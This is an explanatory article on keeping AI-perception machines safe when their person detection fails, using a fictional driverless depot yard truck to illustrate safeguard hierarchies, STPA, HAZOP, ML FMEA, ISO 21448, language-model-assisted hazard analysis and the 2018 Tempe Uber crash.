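# Designing AI-controlled machines to stay safe when their perception fails

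## How learned perception fails and the order in which engineers prefer safeguards

Many vehicles, robots and work machines now steer, brake or move a tool based on how software interprets their sensor readings. Engineers call this learned perception when the software was trained on example data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. It turns camera images, laser scans or radar echoes into a description of the surroundings, such as a list of the people nearby and their distances. This description is sometimes wrong, and a machine heavy or fast enough to injure someone has to stay safe when it is. Safety engineers have long largely agreed on which safeguards to prefer. They first remove the danger if possible, then add equipment that protects people from what remains, and leave warnings and training for last.

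A fictional driverless yard truck serves as the example here, and all its details are assumptions. It works in a freight depot, where it couples to trailers and moves them between parking bays and loading docks. Drivers, dock workers and occasional visitors cross the same tarmac on foot. Cameras around the cab feed a person detector, a neural network trained on labelled images, and the truck slows or stops when the detector finds someone in its way. In machine safety, a hazard is a potential source of harm. The hazard here is a truck and trailer of many tonnes moving where people walk. A more accurate detector does not reduce that hazard, because the truck and trailer weigh just as much.

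### From camera image to brake

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the typical autonomous machine as a combination of sensors, decision and control logic, communications and actuators. On the yard truck, a camera delivers images many times a second. The detector turns each image into a set of boxes, each with a label ("person", "trailer") and a score, and the software discards every box whose score falls below a threshold. Developers choose that threshold by trading off missed people against false alarms. A tracking step links the boxes from successive images and estimates where each person is and how fast they are moving. Planning software compares those movements with the truck's own route and picks a speed, and the controller works the brakes. Everything after the detector may be ordinary, well-tested code, but if the detector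 gets the yard wrong, that code will still carry out a plan based on the error.

A perception failure is a description of the surroundings that is wrong or late enough to affect what the machine does. A ten-centimetre error in an object's position doesn't count if the truck would have braked at the same moment without it. There are five kinds of perception failure.

- A missed object. A worker crouches beside a trailer's landing legs, no box clears the threshold, and the truck carries on at its planned speed.
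- An object that is not there. A flapping tarpaulin produces a "person" and the truck brakes. This is mostly the harmless way to err, though a hard stop can shift a load or surprise whoever is driving behind.
- A wrong class. Someone is pushing a tall cage of parcels, and the detector labels the pair "trolley". The position is right, but the planning software assumes that trolleys stay where they are.
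- A wrong position or speed. The person is in the description, but several metres further off than in the yard, or standing still when in fact walking towards the truck's path.
- A late report. The detector finds the person only after a run of empty images, or an overloaded processor delivers the result after a delay.

These kinds of failure overlap. A late report and an overestimated distance both leave a moving truck less road to stop in. Testing reveals some kinds better than others. The usual accuracy figures for object detectors come from scoring single images, so they reflect misses and false alarms but mostly leave out lateness.

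### Why nothing need be broken

Some perception errors come from the image itself. A distant person covers few pixels, and dusk, rain, fog, snow, smoke and dust all make a person harder to tell from a bollard. Other errors come from training. The National Academies list gaps in the training data, the tendency of learning methods to favour common cases at the expense of rare ones, accidental correlations, and labelling mistakes such as a missing or badly placed box. In their example of an accidental correlation, a system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as evidence for a bear. Similarly, if nearly everyone in a depot's training footage wears a high-visibility vest, the detector may learn to find vests. It could then miss a visitor in a dark coat, and its average accuracy would not reveal that risk.

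Conditions can also drift from the training data after delivery, which researchers call distribution shift. For example, when the operator moves the truck to a second depot, or winter comes, situations that used to be rare become common. The error rate rises even though the software has not changed. The committee concluded that this sort of perception "will never be perfect" and that system designers have to take that into account.

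In an early fatal crash, a car in automated driving mode hit a truck without braking, and the car's driver died. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, attribute the crash to the truck's height, its white colour under a bright sky and the position of the vehicles across the road, none of which is a component failure. (They mistakenly write that the truck's driver died.)

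The standard terms of safety engineering fit errors in learned perception badly. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), the draft revision of the basic international standard for machine designers, defines a failure as a loss of the ability to perform as required, and a fault as an inability to perform as required because of an item's internal state. A detector that misses a crouching worker has not failed in this sense, because it would have missed the same worker on the day it was delivered. The term "fault" can be stretched to cover the miss, since ISO allows a fault to originate in specification or design, but this requires a statement of what the detector was supposed to do, and nobody wrote down what a person looks like. A learned component is specified only by its training examples, which never cover every possible image. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues,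 2021) points out that learned models typically produce some misses and false alarms even on their own test data.

Safety engineers have traditionally treated hardware and software differently. Hardware fails at random, as when a relay wears out, so engineers estimate how often that happens and fit a second relay. Software fails systematically, because a programming mistake gives the same wrong result whenever the same conditions recur, so engineers use reviews and tests to find and remove mistakes. Learned perception shares features of both. Its failures are systematic in that a detector, once its developers have frozen it, will normally give the same output for the same image. But there is no mistaken line of code to correct, and the images that defeat the detector turn up in the yard about as unpredictably as worn relays do, so from outside its misses look random. Duplication, the usual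 remedy for random failure, doesn't help either, because a second copy of the detector looking at the same image would miss the same worker.

Mattiuzzo, Vock and colleagues (2021), who work at two German occupational safety bodies, argue in *Safe machines with – or despite – artificial intelligence* that this division no longer holds for most machine learning. Their main reason is that a model may keep learning in service, so its behaviour is never settled. That reason doesn't apply to a frozen detector like the yard truck's, and they say only that frozen models "may also present challenges" to whoever has to assess them. Earlier in the article they give two better reasons, which apply fully to a frozen detector. Training data are only a subset of the possible inputs, and designers have often been unable to explain, even after the event, why a complex model behaved as it did.

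Their examples include two versions of a driverless transport vehicle that works in an area without access barriers and improves its own navigation by machine learning. They accept the version in which protective sensors and conventionally programmed speed adjustment prevent collisions. As of 2021, they rejected the version in which a learned function that keeps learning adjusts the speed. The rejected vehicle need not introduce any new hazard, they add, but its designers lack a proven way to assess the risk. The yard truck is uncomfortably similar to the rejected vehicle because its collision avoidance depends on a learned detector, although that detector has stopped learning.

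The car industry has a separate standard for this gap. ISO 26262, its main functional safety standard, deals with hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic parts. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) explains that ISO 26262 cannot account for a component's inability to understand its surroundings. ISO/PAS 21448, a full standard since 2022, therefore covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning performance limits and foreseeable misuse when every part is working. The paper also cites Salay and colleagues, who found that about 40% of the software safety methods they examined in ISO 26262 do not apply to learned models.

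### Three orders of preference

If perception will sometimes fail even when nothing is broken, more reliable parts won't help much, and the designer has to choose among other measures. Machine designers take their order of preference from ISO 12100, whose current edition dates from 2010. Its successor is still a draft. The latest text, DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), is from July 2026 and was open for comment until 14 September.

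Inherently safe design comes first, and it is the only step that can eliminate a hazard completely. The designer chooses features of the machine, or of how people interact with it, that remove or reduce the hazard without guards or protective devices. One of ISO's examples is limiting the mass or speed of moving parts, and hence their kinetic energy. In the depot, inherently safe design could mean a layout that gives nobody a reason to walk where the truck drives.

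Safeguarding comes next. ISO distinguishes guards, which are physical barriers, from protective devices such as interlocks and person-sensing equipment. The distinction matters little for a vehicle, so "protective device" can cover both. Here it means equipment, such as an interlocked gate or an automatic brake, that acts by itself to prevent harm from a remaining hazard. ISO also puts emergency stops at this level, as "complementary" measures, although a stop button does nothing until a person presses it.

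The last step is information for use, which covers operating instructions, warnings about the remaining risks, training requirements and recommended protective equipment such as vests. ISO does not let a designer substitute it for the earlier steps, and rules out relying on people's training or experience wherever design or safeguarding is practicable. The designer works iteratively, checking after each step whether the risk is low enough and whether the new measure has created a new hazard. This order of steps also has legal force in the European Union.

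Occupational health uses a longer list, usually with five levels: elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and personal protective equipment. The lists differ largely because they are meant for different readers. ISO 12100 is written for designers who can still change the machine, while the workplace list also has to serve employers who have already bought it, so it gives a more detailed breakdown of the measures a site can take itself, from traffic rules to vests. In *Safety Hierarchy*, the human factors specialist Marc Green compares several published versions, including one with six levels and a separate place for warning systems, and says the exact order of the lower levels depends somewhat on the situation.

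The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, also has five levels but defines them differently. It separates eliminating a hazard from reducing it, while ISO combines the two in one step. It also puts warning devices, which detect a dangerous condition and alert people to it, on their own level above signs and training, whereas ISO groups them all under information for use. A siren that sounds when the yard truck approaches a walker therefore ranks above a painted sign in the military standard, but both are on the bottom step in ISO's.

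| What the measure does | ISO 12100 | Workplace hierarchy | MIL-STD-882E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the hazard | Inherently safe design | Elimination | Design selection |
| Lessens the hazard | Inherently safe design | Substitution | Design alteration |
| Acts by itself against a hazard that remains | Safeguarding | Engineering controls | Engineered features or devices |
| Alerts people to a danger present now | Information for use | Administrative controls, or a level of its own | Warning devices |
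| Tells or trains people how to behave | Information for use | Administrative controls | Signage, procedures, training, protective equipment |
| Protects the wearer | Information for use | Personal protective equipment | Signage, procedures, training, protective equipment |

The Department of Defense is more direct than ISO about the limits of relying on people. Where a mishap could kill, as a collision with the yard truck could, programmes should avoid relying only on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. Nobody may record a hazard as eliminated on the basis of training or warnings. The department is less strict than ISO about cost. Its programmes reduce risk "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance", whereas ISO has designers consider safety first, then the machine's ability to do its job, then usability, and cost last.

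### What has to go right at the moment of danger

ISO prefers this order because measures inherent in the machine's design will probably stay effective, while even well-designed safeguards can fail or people can defeat them, and users may not follow the information they are given. The wording is nearly the same in ISO (2003), so nobody wrote it with neural networks in mind.

This order reflects how many things have to go right when a person is in danger. Suppose the depot's doors, staff parking and footpaths are all on the far side of the building from the truck's route. Nothing has to work when the truck passes, because nobody is there. If people share the tarmac with the truck and rely on its automatic brake, the lens has to be clean and the light sufficient. The detector has to return a box in the right place and early enough, the command has to reach the brakes, and the tyres have to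 grip. If a sign replaces the brake, a worker has to have read it, remember it, notice the truck, judge its speed and step back, perhaps on a wet night at the end of a shift. A remote supervisor with a stop button has to be looking at the right screen.

Green applies a narrower version of the same idea, ranking measures by how much they depend on the user's behaviour. Design changes and tamper-proof guards that fully separate people from the hazard do not depend on it. Guards that someone can bypass depend on it somewhat, and warnings, training, procedures and protective clothing depend on it almost entirely. Green calls the hierarchy a rule of thumb, not a scientific principle, though research on warnings largely supports its lower end.

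False alarms give people an incentive to bypass safeguards. ISO tells designers to consider such incentives, and lists slowed production as one of them. A truck that keeps stopping for tarpaulins slows production every day, and somebody will eventually ask for a higher detection threshold.

Learned perception also makes the middle of the ranking less certain. ISO asks designers to allow for the low reliability of measures that depend on users, compared with "proven technical risk reduction measures". A light curtain, which stops a machine when something interrupts its beams, is proven in this sense. A trained person detector mostly is not. According to the National Academies, current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because they discount rare events and cannot guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions. A brake that acts on such a detector is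 still a protective device by function, and on paper it outranks a warning. But the designer cannot credit it with the reliability of a light curtain, and only evidence about that detector and that yard can settle whether it does better than an alert human driver. The top of the ranking holds regardless of the detector's error rate.

### Four strategies, and two meanings of "inherently safe"

Writers on machine learning more often use a different scheme, devised by philosophers. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 principles from the safety engineering literature and sorted them into four categories: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. Varshney and Alemzadeh looked for a counterpart to each category in machine learning.

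Inherently safe design removes the hazard instead of controlling it. Varshney and Alemzadeh give the example of building an airship that doesn't use hydrogen, rather than adding equipment to stop the hydrogen from igniting.

Safety reserves are strength or distance beyond the expected need. A safety factor is the ratio of the greatest load a structure bears without failing to the load its designers planned for, and a safety margin is the difference between the two. In machine learning, a reserve guards against a mismatch between the training data and real use. Let θ be the unknown mismatch, R(h, θ) the expected loss of a model h under it, and R₀(θ) the lowest expected loss any model could reach if θ were known. The developer picks the h that keeps the largest possible value of either R(h, θ)/R₀(θ) or R(h, θ) − R₀(θ) small. The ratio corresponds to a safety factor and the difference to a safety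 margin. The truck could keep a reserve simply by braking earlier than the estimated distance requires.

Safe fail means that a system remains safe when it fails, as with an electrical fuse or the dead man's switch on a train. A learned model with a "reject option" gives no answer when it cannot give a reliable one, and a person decides instead. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe two limits of this approach. First, models usually treat an input as doubtful when it lies near the boundary between two classes, but distance from that boundary means very little in regions where there were no training examples. Second, a person can step in only when there is time. For decisions that must be made within milliseconds, they see no option except to stop operations in some reasonable manner. For a machine, this means moving to a safe state, which is often but not always standing still.

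They define procedural safeguards as measures outside the system's core functions, such as audits, training and posted warnings. They also include open data and better-designed tools for the people who set models up. For machines, a narrower definition is more useful, in which a procedural safeguard is one that works only if a person acts on it. Warnings, instructions, training, supervision and taking over control all qualify.

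Unlike the steps of ISO 12100, the four strategies are unranked categories, and a design can use all of them at once. In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) argues for doing so even when the numbers seem to make it unnecessary. His example is a ship with a convincing plan for making it unsinkable, and a risk analysis showing that lifeboats would cost more than 1,000 million dollars per life saved. Hansson would keep the lifeboats because the analysis may be wrong, and the outcome would then be disastrous. The same argument can be made for guarding against a person detector's misses even when its measured miss rate seems too low to matter.

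The scheme's one real drawback is that the term "inherently safe" changed meaning when it was applied to machine learning. Varshney and Alemzadeh use it for a learned model that people can interpret, or one that uses only inputs causally related to the outcome. This is reasonable up to a point, because engineers who can read a model can find and remove a rule such as "snow means bear". They write that they know of no self-driving car with an inherently safe design in this sense. Mohseni and colleagues, following their scheme, judged in 2020 that "Inherently Safe AI" was still far off and concentrated on other strategies.

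In machine safety, "inherently safe" describes a machine that does no serious harm even when the model inside it is wrong. A machine can meet either meaning of the term without meeting the other. A fully readable detector on the yard truck still can't find a person hidden by fog, and the truck is still heavy enough to do serious harm. A small cart that is too slow and light to hurt anyone is inherently safe even if it runs on an opaque neural network. People who design or approve machines should use the second meaning, because it concerns what happens to the person in front of the machine. Inherently safe design therefore means removing a hazard, or making it less severe, so that nothing has to detect it or react to it.

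ISO's boundary between inherently safe design and safeguarding has been a little blurred, and the draft revision sharpens it. The contents list of Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012), whose text is identical to ISO's 2010 edition, has a clause on control systems under inherently safe design. The ISO draft moves the requirements for control systems to safeguarding. A designer working from the older text could perhaps classify a carefully engineered detection and braking system as inherently safe design, the first step, but that would be hard to defend under the new text.

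Inherently safe design and protective devices are the design-level safeguards, as opposed to procedural ones such as signs and rules. The yard truck currently has little or no inherently safe design. Its only protective device is the brake triggered by the person detector, and the only other safeguards are whatever signs and rules the depot has.

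## Finding the perception failures that can cause harm

Only some of the yard truck's possible perception failures would injure someone, and its designer has to know which. Hazard analysis is the organised search for those failures. Engineers can work down from an accident to its possible causes, or up from each stage of perception to what could happen if that stage fails, and a machine that relies on learned perception needs both kinds of analysis.

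### Working down from the accident

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a widely used method for working down from a harm to its possible causes. Older methods such as fault tree analysis treat an accident as a chain of failures and give each link a probability. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) treats it as a loss of control, in which a person or a computer gave a command that was wrong for the circumstances or withheld one that was needed. STPA suits learned perception because this loss of control can happen even when every part is working to specification.

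The analysis has four steps. First, the analyst lists the losses that anyone with a stake in the machine would find unacceptable. For the yard truck, these might be the death or injury of a person in the depot, and damage to vehicles or freight. Next, the analyst lists the hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are at their worst, and that the system should never enter. ISO uses the word differently, for the heavy truck moving where people walk, so "hazardous state" is a better name for STPA's meaning. The truck's main hazardous state is moving towards a person who is closer than its stopping distance.

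Leveson and Thomas advise limiting the list to about seven to ten hazardous states and leaving components out of it. Camera failure, for example, is a possible cause of a hazardous state, and an analyst who starts with it will find little besides camera problems. Inverting a hazardous state gives a safety constraint, such as "the truck must always be able to stop before it reaches a person." Because this constraint doesn't mention a detector, the designer can still consider alternatives to perception that might satisfy it, such as a fence or a walking-pace speed limit.

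The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. Suppose the depot plans to add a remote supervisor who will watch the truck's camera images and be able to stop it. The supervisor goes at the top of the diagram, followed by the driving software, then the brakes and steering, and finally the truck. Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up. Each controller, human or not, has a process model, which is its internal picture of the thing it controls and the surroundings. The driving software's process model is the description of the surroundings that learned perception produces, while the supervisor's is a mental picture built up from the images on a screen.

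Drawing the diagram can be enough to expose a flaw. In the depot's plan, the supervisor receives the camera images but not what the detector has found in them. A supervisor who sees a worker on the screen therefore can't tell whether the truck is about to brake.

In the third step the analyst takes each command in the diagram and asks how it could be unsafe. STPA allows four answers. For the truck's brake command they look like this:

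- Not given when needed. The driving software does not command braking while a person is in the truck's path and within its stopping distance.
- Given when it does harm. The software commands full braking while a van is following closely. Braking too weakly, or unevenly so that the truck swerves, also belongs here.
- Given at the wrong time. The software commands braking only after the truck has passed the last point at which it could have stopped.
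- Stopped too soon or kept up too long. The software releases the brake while the person is still in the path, perhaps because the worker bent down and the detector's box vanished.

Leveson and Thomas call these four categories provably complete, but an analyst can still leave out an entry that belongs in one of them. Each entry names the controller, the command, the type of error, the circumstances and the hazardous state that could result. The circumstances must be the actual ones, not those the software perceives. "The software does not brake when it wrongly takes the path to be clear" is a badly formed entry because it includes one cause in the description of the problem and so hides the others.

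### From "brake not applied" to a wrong picture of the yard

In the fourth step, the analyst looks for causes by writing loss scenarios. For the entry "brake not applied while a person is in the path", some scenarios explain how the truck could keep moving even though the software commanded braking, because of worn pads, a lost message or ice. The rest explain why the software never sent the command. Either it failed to command braking despite having a correct description of the yard, or the description was wrong.

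Leveson regards a mismatch between the process model and the real process as a frequent cause of accidents, and Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies this point to machine learning. Thomas (2024) teaches the step with a spacecraft whose computer switches off the thrusters in flight because its process model wrongly shows the craft on the ground. The Mars Polar Lander failed in nearly the same way. According to the handbook, unfolding the landing legs produced false signals from the touchdown sensors, and the software shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. Engineers had expected this sensor noise, but nobody had included it in the software requirements.

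The yard truck's wrong description is "path clear", and the analyst keeps asking why until they reach a cause that a designer can change. Perhaps no box cleared the threshold because the worker was crouching and the training images showed few crouching people. That gap may have arisen because whoever ordered the images asked only for "pedestrians". Perhaps the detector found the worker in every third image, and the tracking step discarded boxes that did not persist. Or perhaps the software tracked someone walking behind a parked trailer, deleted the track after a second without a box, and then treated the ground behind the trailer as empty.

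In that last scenario, the detector correctly reported that nobody was visible, and a perfect detector would have led to the same collision. The flaw is a design decision about what the machine should assume about areas its cameras can't see, and no amount of detector testing would reveal it.

Beginners tend to get stuck at this step, and two analysts can produce very different lists. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for scenarios, partly to give beginners more guidance and partly to let reviewers check for gaps. The step can also be a lot of work. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, calculate that a small system with 20 control actions could have 80 unsafe control actions, which could lead to 320 loss scenarios.

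Leveson and Thomas are more optimistic about the effort STPA takes. They write that in every comparison with older methods, it found all the scenarios the others found and many more, at much lower cost. They are describing their own method, and their handbook cites workshop presentations as evidence, so the claim about cost in particular needs some caution.

### Working up from the light source

An analyst using STPA can identify that the description was wrong, but gets little help in working out how a lens, a sensor or a neural network could make it wrong. For this, Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, adapt the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. A HAZOP team applies a fixed set of guidewords, such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "late", to each flow in a plant, and asks what could cause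 each deviation and what would follow. Molloy and McDermid accept STPA for the vehicle as a whole, but argue that HAZOP suits sensing better because sensing is a flow of information and HAZOP is built around flows.

Their version has ten guidewords. "No" means that perception leaves out something relevant, and "as well as" means that it adds something that isn't there. "Other than" means a wrong class, and "reverse" means a wrong sign, such as when the software reports that a person walking towards the vehicle is walking away. They drop two classical guidewords, "before" and "after", and add "intermittent" for an object that comes and goes between images or keeps changing class. Several of the ten overlap, as they acknowledge, and the list might shrink with experience.

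Their examples come from real systems. One car's display showed a cloud formation as a crossing truck, and another car mistook the moon for an amber traffic light. The cloud error was probably harmless, since the false truck would vanish as the car drove on. The moon error might have been dangerous, because a car that slows for a non-existent light could be hit from behind. Whether a deviation is dangerous depends on where it happens, so they assess each one by type of road. For example, a car whose software detects lane markings that aren't there may cross into another lane on a motorway, but into oncoming traffic on a smaller road.

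Molloy and McDermid apply the guidewords to the quantities that perception passes to the decision software, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead. The designer of the yard truck can apply them at every stage of perception: the light, the scene, the lens, the image, the detector's boxes, and the track of a moving person. "More" light means low sun shining into the camera. A "late" image suggests an overloaded processor, and an "intermittent" track means that the software keeps losing a walker and starting again. This takes more work, but it helps the designer choose a remedy, which depends on the stage where the failure occurs. The final description omits a person lost in glare just as it omits a person lost behind a trailer, but a second kind of sensor may help only with the glare.

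| Condition | Stage and guideword | Effect on the yard truck | Candidate safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun ahead | Light, "more" | Glare washes out part of the image, and the detector reports a walker late or not at all | A sensor that needs no daylight, with its own connection to the brake |
| Person behind a trailer | Scene, "part of" | No box until the person steps out, already too close | Very low speed past trailer ends; footpaths that come out elsewhere |
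| Crouching person | Boxes, "no" | The score stays below the threshold and the truck keeps its planned speed | An interlock that holds the truck while anyone is working at a trailer |
| Dirty lens | Lens, "less" | Distant people disappear first, so reports come late | A lens washer, and an image check that slows or stops the truck |

None of the safeguards in the table requires a more accurate detector. More training images of crouching people would also be worth having, but they would only help the detector miss people less often, without changing what happens after a miss.

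Some deviations are easy to catch. For example, "reverse" applied to a distance gives a negative number, which is physically impossible, so the software can reject it and report a fault. Molloy and McDermid mention a medical device that caused two deaths at least partly because it did not respond to impossible values.

An analyst who looks only for deviations will miss hazards that arise when the learned component's output is correct. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, describe a lane-keeping system that accurately measures its distance from the traces of a lane marking that road workers have removed, and the car leaves its lane as a result. A similar hazard can occur in the yard. The detector correctly labels a parked lorry as a lorry, the planning software leaves a normal gap beside it, and the lorry's driver opens the door and climbs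 down into that gap. The fix is a rule about parked lorries.

### Errors that enter before delivery

Many of the weaknesses in the table date from the months before the truck was built, when people decided which images to collect and how to label them. In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method from manufacturing, a team goes through a product or process step by step and lists how each step could fail and with what effect. *The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025), from the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics and the testing firm TÜV Rheinland, adapts this method to the development of a machine-learning model. It divides development into eleven steps, from requesting data to analyzing feedback from the field.

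Each step has typical failures and suggested remedies. If data collection takes too long, the seasons change and the model learns from outdated conditions. A test set derived from the training set gives false confidence. For failures that arise when a model continues to learn in service, the suggested remedy is to prohibit such learning.

For the yard truck, the labelling guide would be one of the first things to check. If it told annotators to skip anyone more than half hidden, perhaps to save time and avoid arguments, training would have taught the detector to treat a pair of legs under a trailer as background. Inspecting the finished detector would not reveal the cause, and testing would miss the problem because the same annotators would have skipped such people in the test images too.

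Teams usually rank the entries in such an analysis by a risk priority number, the product of ratings for severity, frequency, and difficulty of detection. On the usual 1-to-10 scales, a fatal failure rated 10 for severity, 2 for frequency, and 3 for difficulty of detection scores 60, the same as a scraped bumper rated 4 × 5 × 3. Any failure that could kill someone should therefore stay on the list, whatever its score.

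Some of the template's remedies don't correct the failures they are paired with. Automated tuning of the model's settings is listed for the choice of a wrong algorithm, but tuning leaves that algorithm in place. Keeping records of data transformations is listed for poor feature engineering, but records only help people find the mistake. Schmitt and colleagues left a worked example for a later publication, so *The ML FMEA* offers a sensible checklist but no evidence that teams who use it build safer models.

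### Triggering conditions and scenarios nobody has listed

ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, provides a way to connect these findings, and its main ideas also apply to a depot. One is the triggering condition, a specific condition in a scenario that starts a system reaction leading towards hazardous behaviour. It does this by activating a functional insufficiency, which is either a limit on what the system can do or a gap in its specification.

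The harm arises only when an external condition and a weakness in the perception system combine. Low sun is harmless to a truck that finds people by radar, and a detector that copes badly with glare may work all day under cloud. An analyst should therefore record the condition and the weakness together, along with the behaviour that follows. For example, when the sun is low and the detector's training data included few backlit people, the truck doesn't brake for someone walking to the west. A tester can then recreate the situation, and the designer can either improve the detector or have the depot keep the truck off westward routes in the late afternoon.

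The standard also sorts all scenarios by whether anyone has identified them and whether they are hazardous. Designers reduce the known hazardous group by changing the machine or restricting where and when it works. They reduce the unknown hazardous group by identifying the scenarios in it, which makes them known. The four rows in the table above describe known hazardous scenarios, and each scenario stays in that group until somebody has shown that its candidate safeguard works.

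No one can list the unknown hazardous scenarios or count them directly. Analysis on paper uncovers some, and trial runs in the yard uncover others that no one would have thought of in a meeting, such as a worker carrying a mirror. If trials in new conditions keep producing surprises, many more probably remain. Statistics can show how much trouble-free running is needed to support a claim about failure rates. Which scenarios are unknown or hazardous also changes after delivery, as conditions drift from those the original team considered.

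### Where each method is blind, and how analyses go wrong

STPA is the strongest of these methods for finding accidents in which every component works as intended. Examining the control structure revealed the unseen ground behind the trailer, the brake released too soon and the supervisor without the detector's output. STPA is weaker on optics and data, because a team with no camera engineer will write "incorrect feedback" and move on, whereas a HAZOP team has to consider glare, mud and flicker one at a time. Molloy and McDermid also report that, in their experience, STPA is limited where a driver and an automated system share control, though extended models can address this.

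HAZOP starts from a flow that someone has already drawn, so it seldom leads a team to ask whether the truck should be in that part of the yard at all. An ML FMEA can find causes, such as the labelling guide, that the other two methods would find only by luck. It doesn't cover anything that programmers wrote by hand, including the tracking rules. ISO 21448's sorting of scenarios is more a way to keep records than a way to search, and it is useful because it includes a place for scenarios that the team has not yet found.

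Two of the methods can be used together to find different kinds of hazard. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analysed a two-armed robot prototype that holds patients in position for breast X-rays. It used a relative of HAZOP to find technical and procedural deviations, and STPA to find unsafe actions arising from what patients and staff do. Many of the hazards it found came from mismatched timing, premature actions and people misreading the state of the system, without any component failing. This is a single early-stage project, and it was not designed to measure which method found more hazards.

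Stopping at "detector misses person" can spoil any of these analyses. That entry is true of every detector, and it points to no remedy except a better detector. A useful entry describes which person is missed, where, in what light and for how long, and what the truck does next. It helps to assume that the miss lasts for the whole approach and to ask whether anything else would stop the truck, which in the present design nothing would.

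The other habit is to close an entry with "operator will intervene". Leveson and Thomas don't allow analysts to drop an unsafe control action because a safeguard exists, since STPA considers the worst case, in which the safeguard may not work. The remote supervisor is another controller in the diagram, so the analyst has to examine the supervisor's stop command like any other, including the cases where it comes late or not at all. For example, the supervisor watches the yard through the same cameras as the detector, so glare from a low sun that hides a walker from the detector also hides the walker from the supervisor, however alert the supervisor is. Safety engineers call this a common cause, meaning a single condition that defeats two safeguards at once.

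### What language models add

STPA can generate hundreds of entries, so several teams have tried using language models to do the analysis. Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the handbook's example of an aircraft braking system, including an image of the control structure. They asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA judged 39 of the control actions correct and useful, 6 correct but useless, and 5 incorrect. They judged 49 of the loss scenarios correct and useful. Earlier studies cited in the paper had found that about half or less of such output was correct.

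The figure of 49 out of 50 is much less impressive than it looks. The handbook illustrates hazards with examples from several industries, and Raeisdanaei and colleagues included all these examples in the prompt. As a result, 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned hazards from systems other than aircraft brakes, such as a communication error that prevented a satellite from collecting data. The annotators marked all 22 correct and useful. Excluding them leaves 27 correct and useful scenarios out of the 50, which is close to the earlier results. Raeisdanaei and colleagues also acknowledge that the model may have seen the handbook in training.

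In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o to analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. The model generated 1,159 hazards from 145 losses for less than two dollars, then merged them into 50 with human supervision. Some were worth finding, such as recommending trails during dangerous conditions. Others, such as the lack of a central dashboard, describe missing solutions, which Leveson and Thomas would exclude from a list of hazards. The app is also very different from a machine that can crush someone.

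Newer models are much better than GPT-4o, so these error rates are probably out of date. The more lasting problem is that neither team checked how many dangerous scenarios the model had left out, which is the number that matters for hazard analysis. Raeisdanaei and colleagues counted how many of the generated scenarios were acceptable, and Hong and colleagues offered an illustration without a score. A reviewer can reject a bad suggestion in a minute, but a missing one may go unnoticed until somebody is hurt. For now, a sensible use is to have people do the analysis first and then ask a model what they forgot. If the model goes first, a tired team can easily see a long, fluent list and assume the work is finished.

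### The Tempe crash as a test

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, is one of the most detailed public records of a perception failure. The car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software then repeatedly changed its classification of her. It reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

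| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
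| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted where an object would go partly from where it had been. Whenever the class changed, it discarded that history. An object classed as "other" also counted as static. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but after each change the software started again with an object that had only just appeared. It never classified her as a pedestrian. (Molloy and McDermid write that it did so 1.2 seconds before impact, but according to the NTSB the class at that moment was "bicycle".)

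At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 20 m/s. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s², with deceleration increasing at no more than 5 m/s³. Within those limits, reaching full braking takes 1.4 seconds and about 26 metres, and stopping from there takes about 16 metres more. The car could therefore have stopped in about 42 metres, with more than 30 to spare. Immediate braking at 2.6 seconds before impact, with about 48 metres left, would just have been enough.

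STPA's third step would have produced the entry "the driving system does not brake while a person is crossing ahead", and an analyst listing the circumstances would have had good reason to include crossings away from a crosswalk. Uber's designers appear not to have done so. Fortune (2019) quotes an NTSB report as saying that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". According to the final report, however, the software could predict such a crossing, but only for someone it had continuously classified as a pedestrian.

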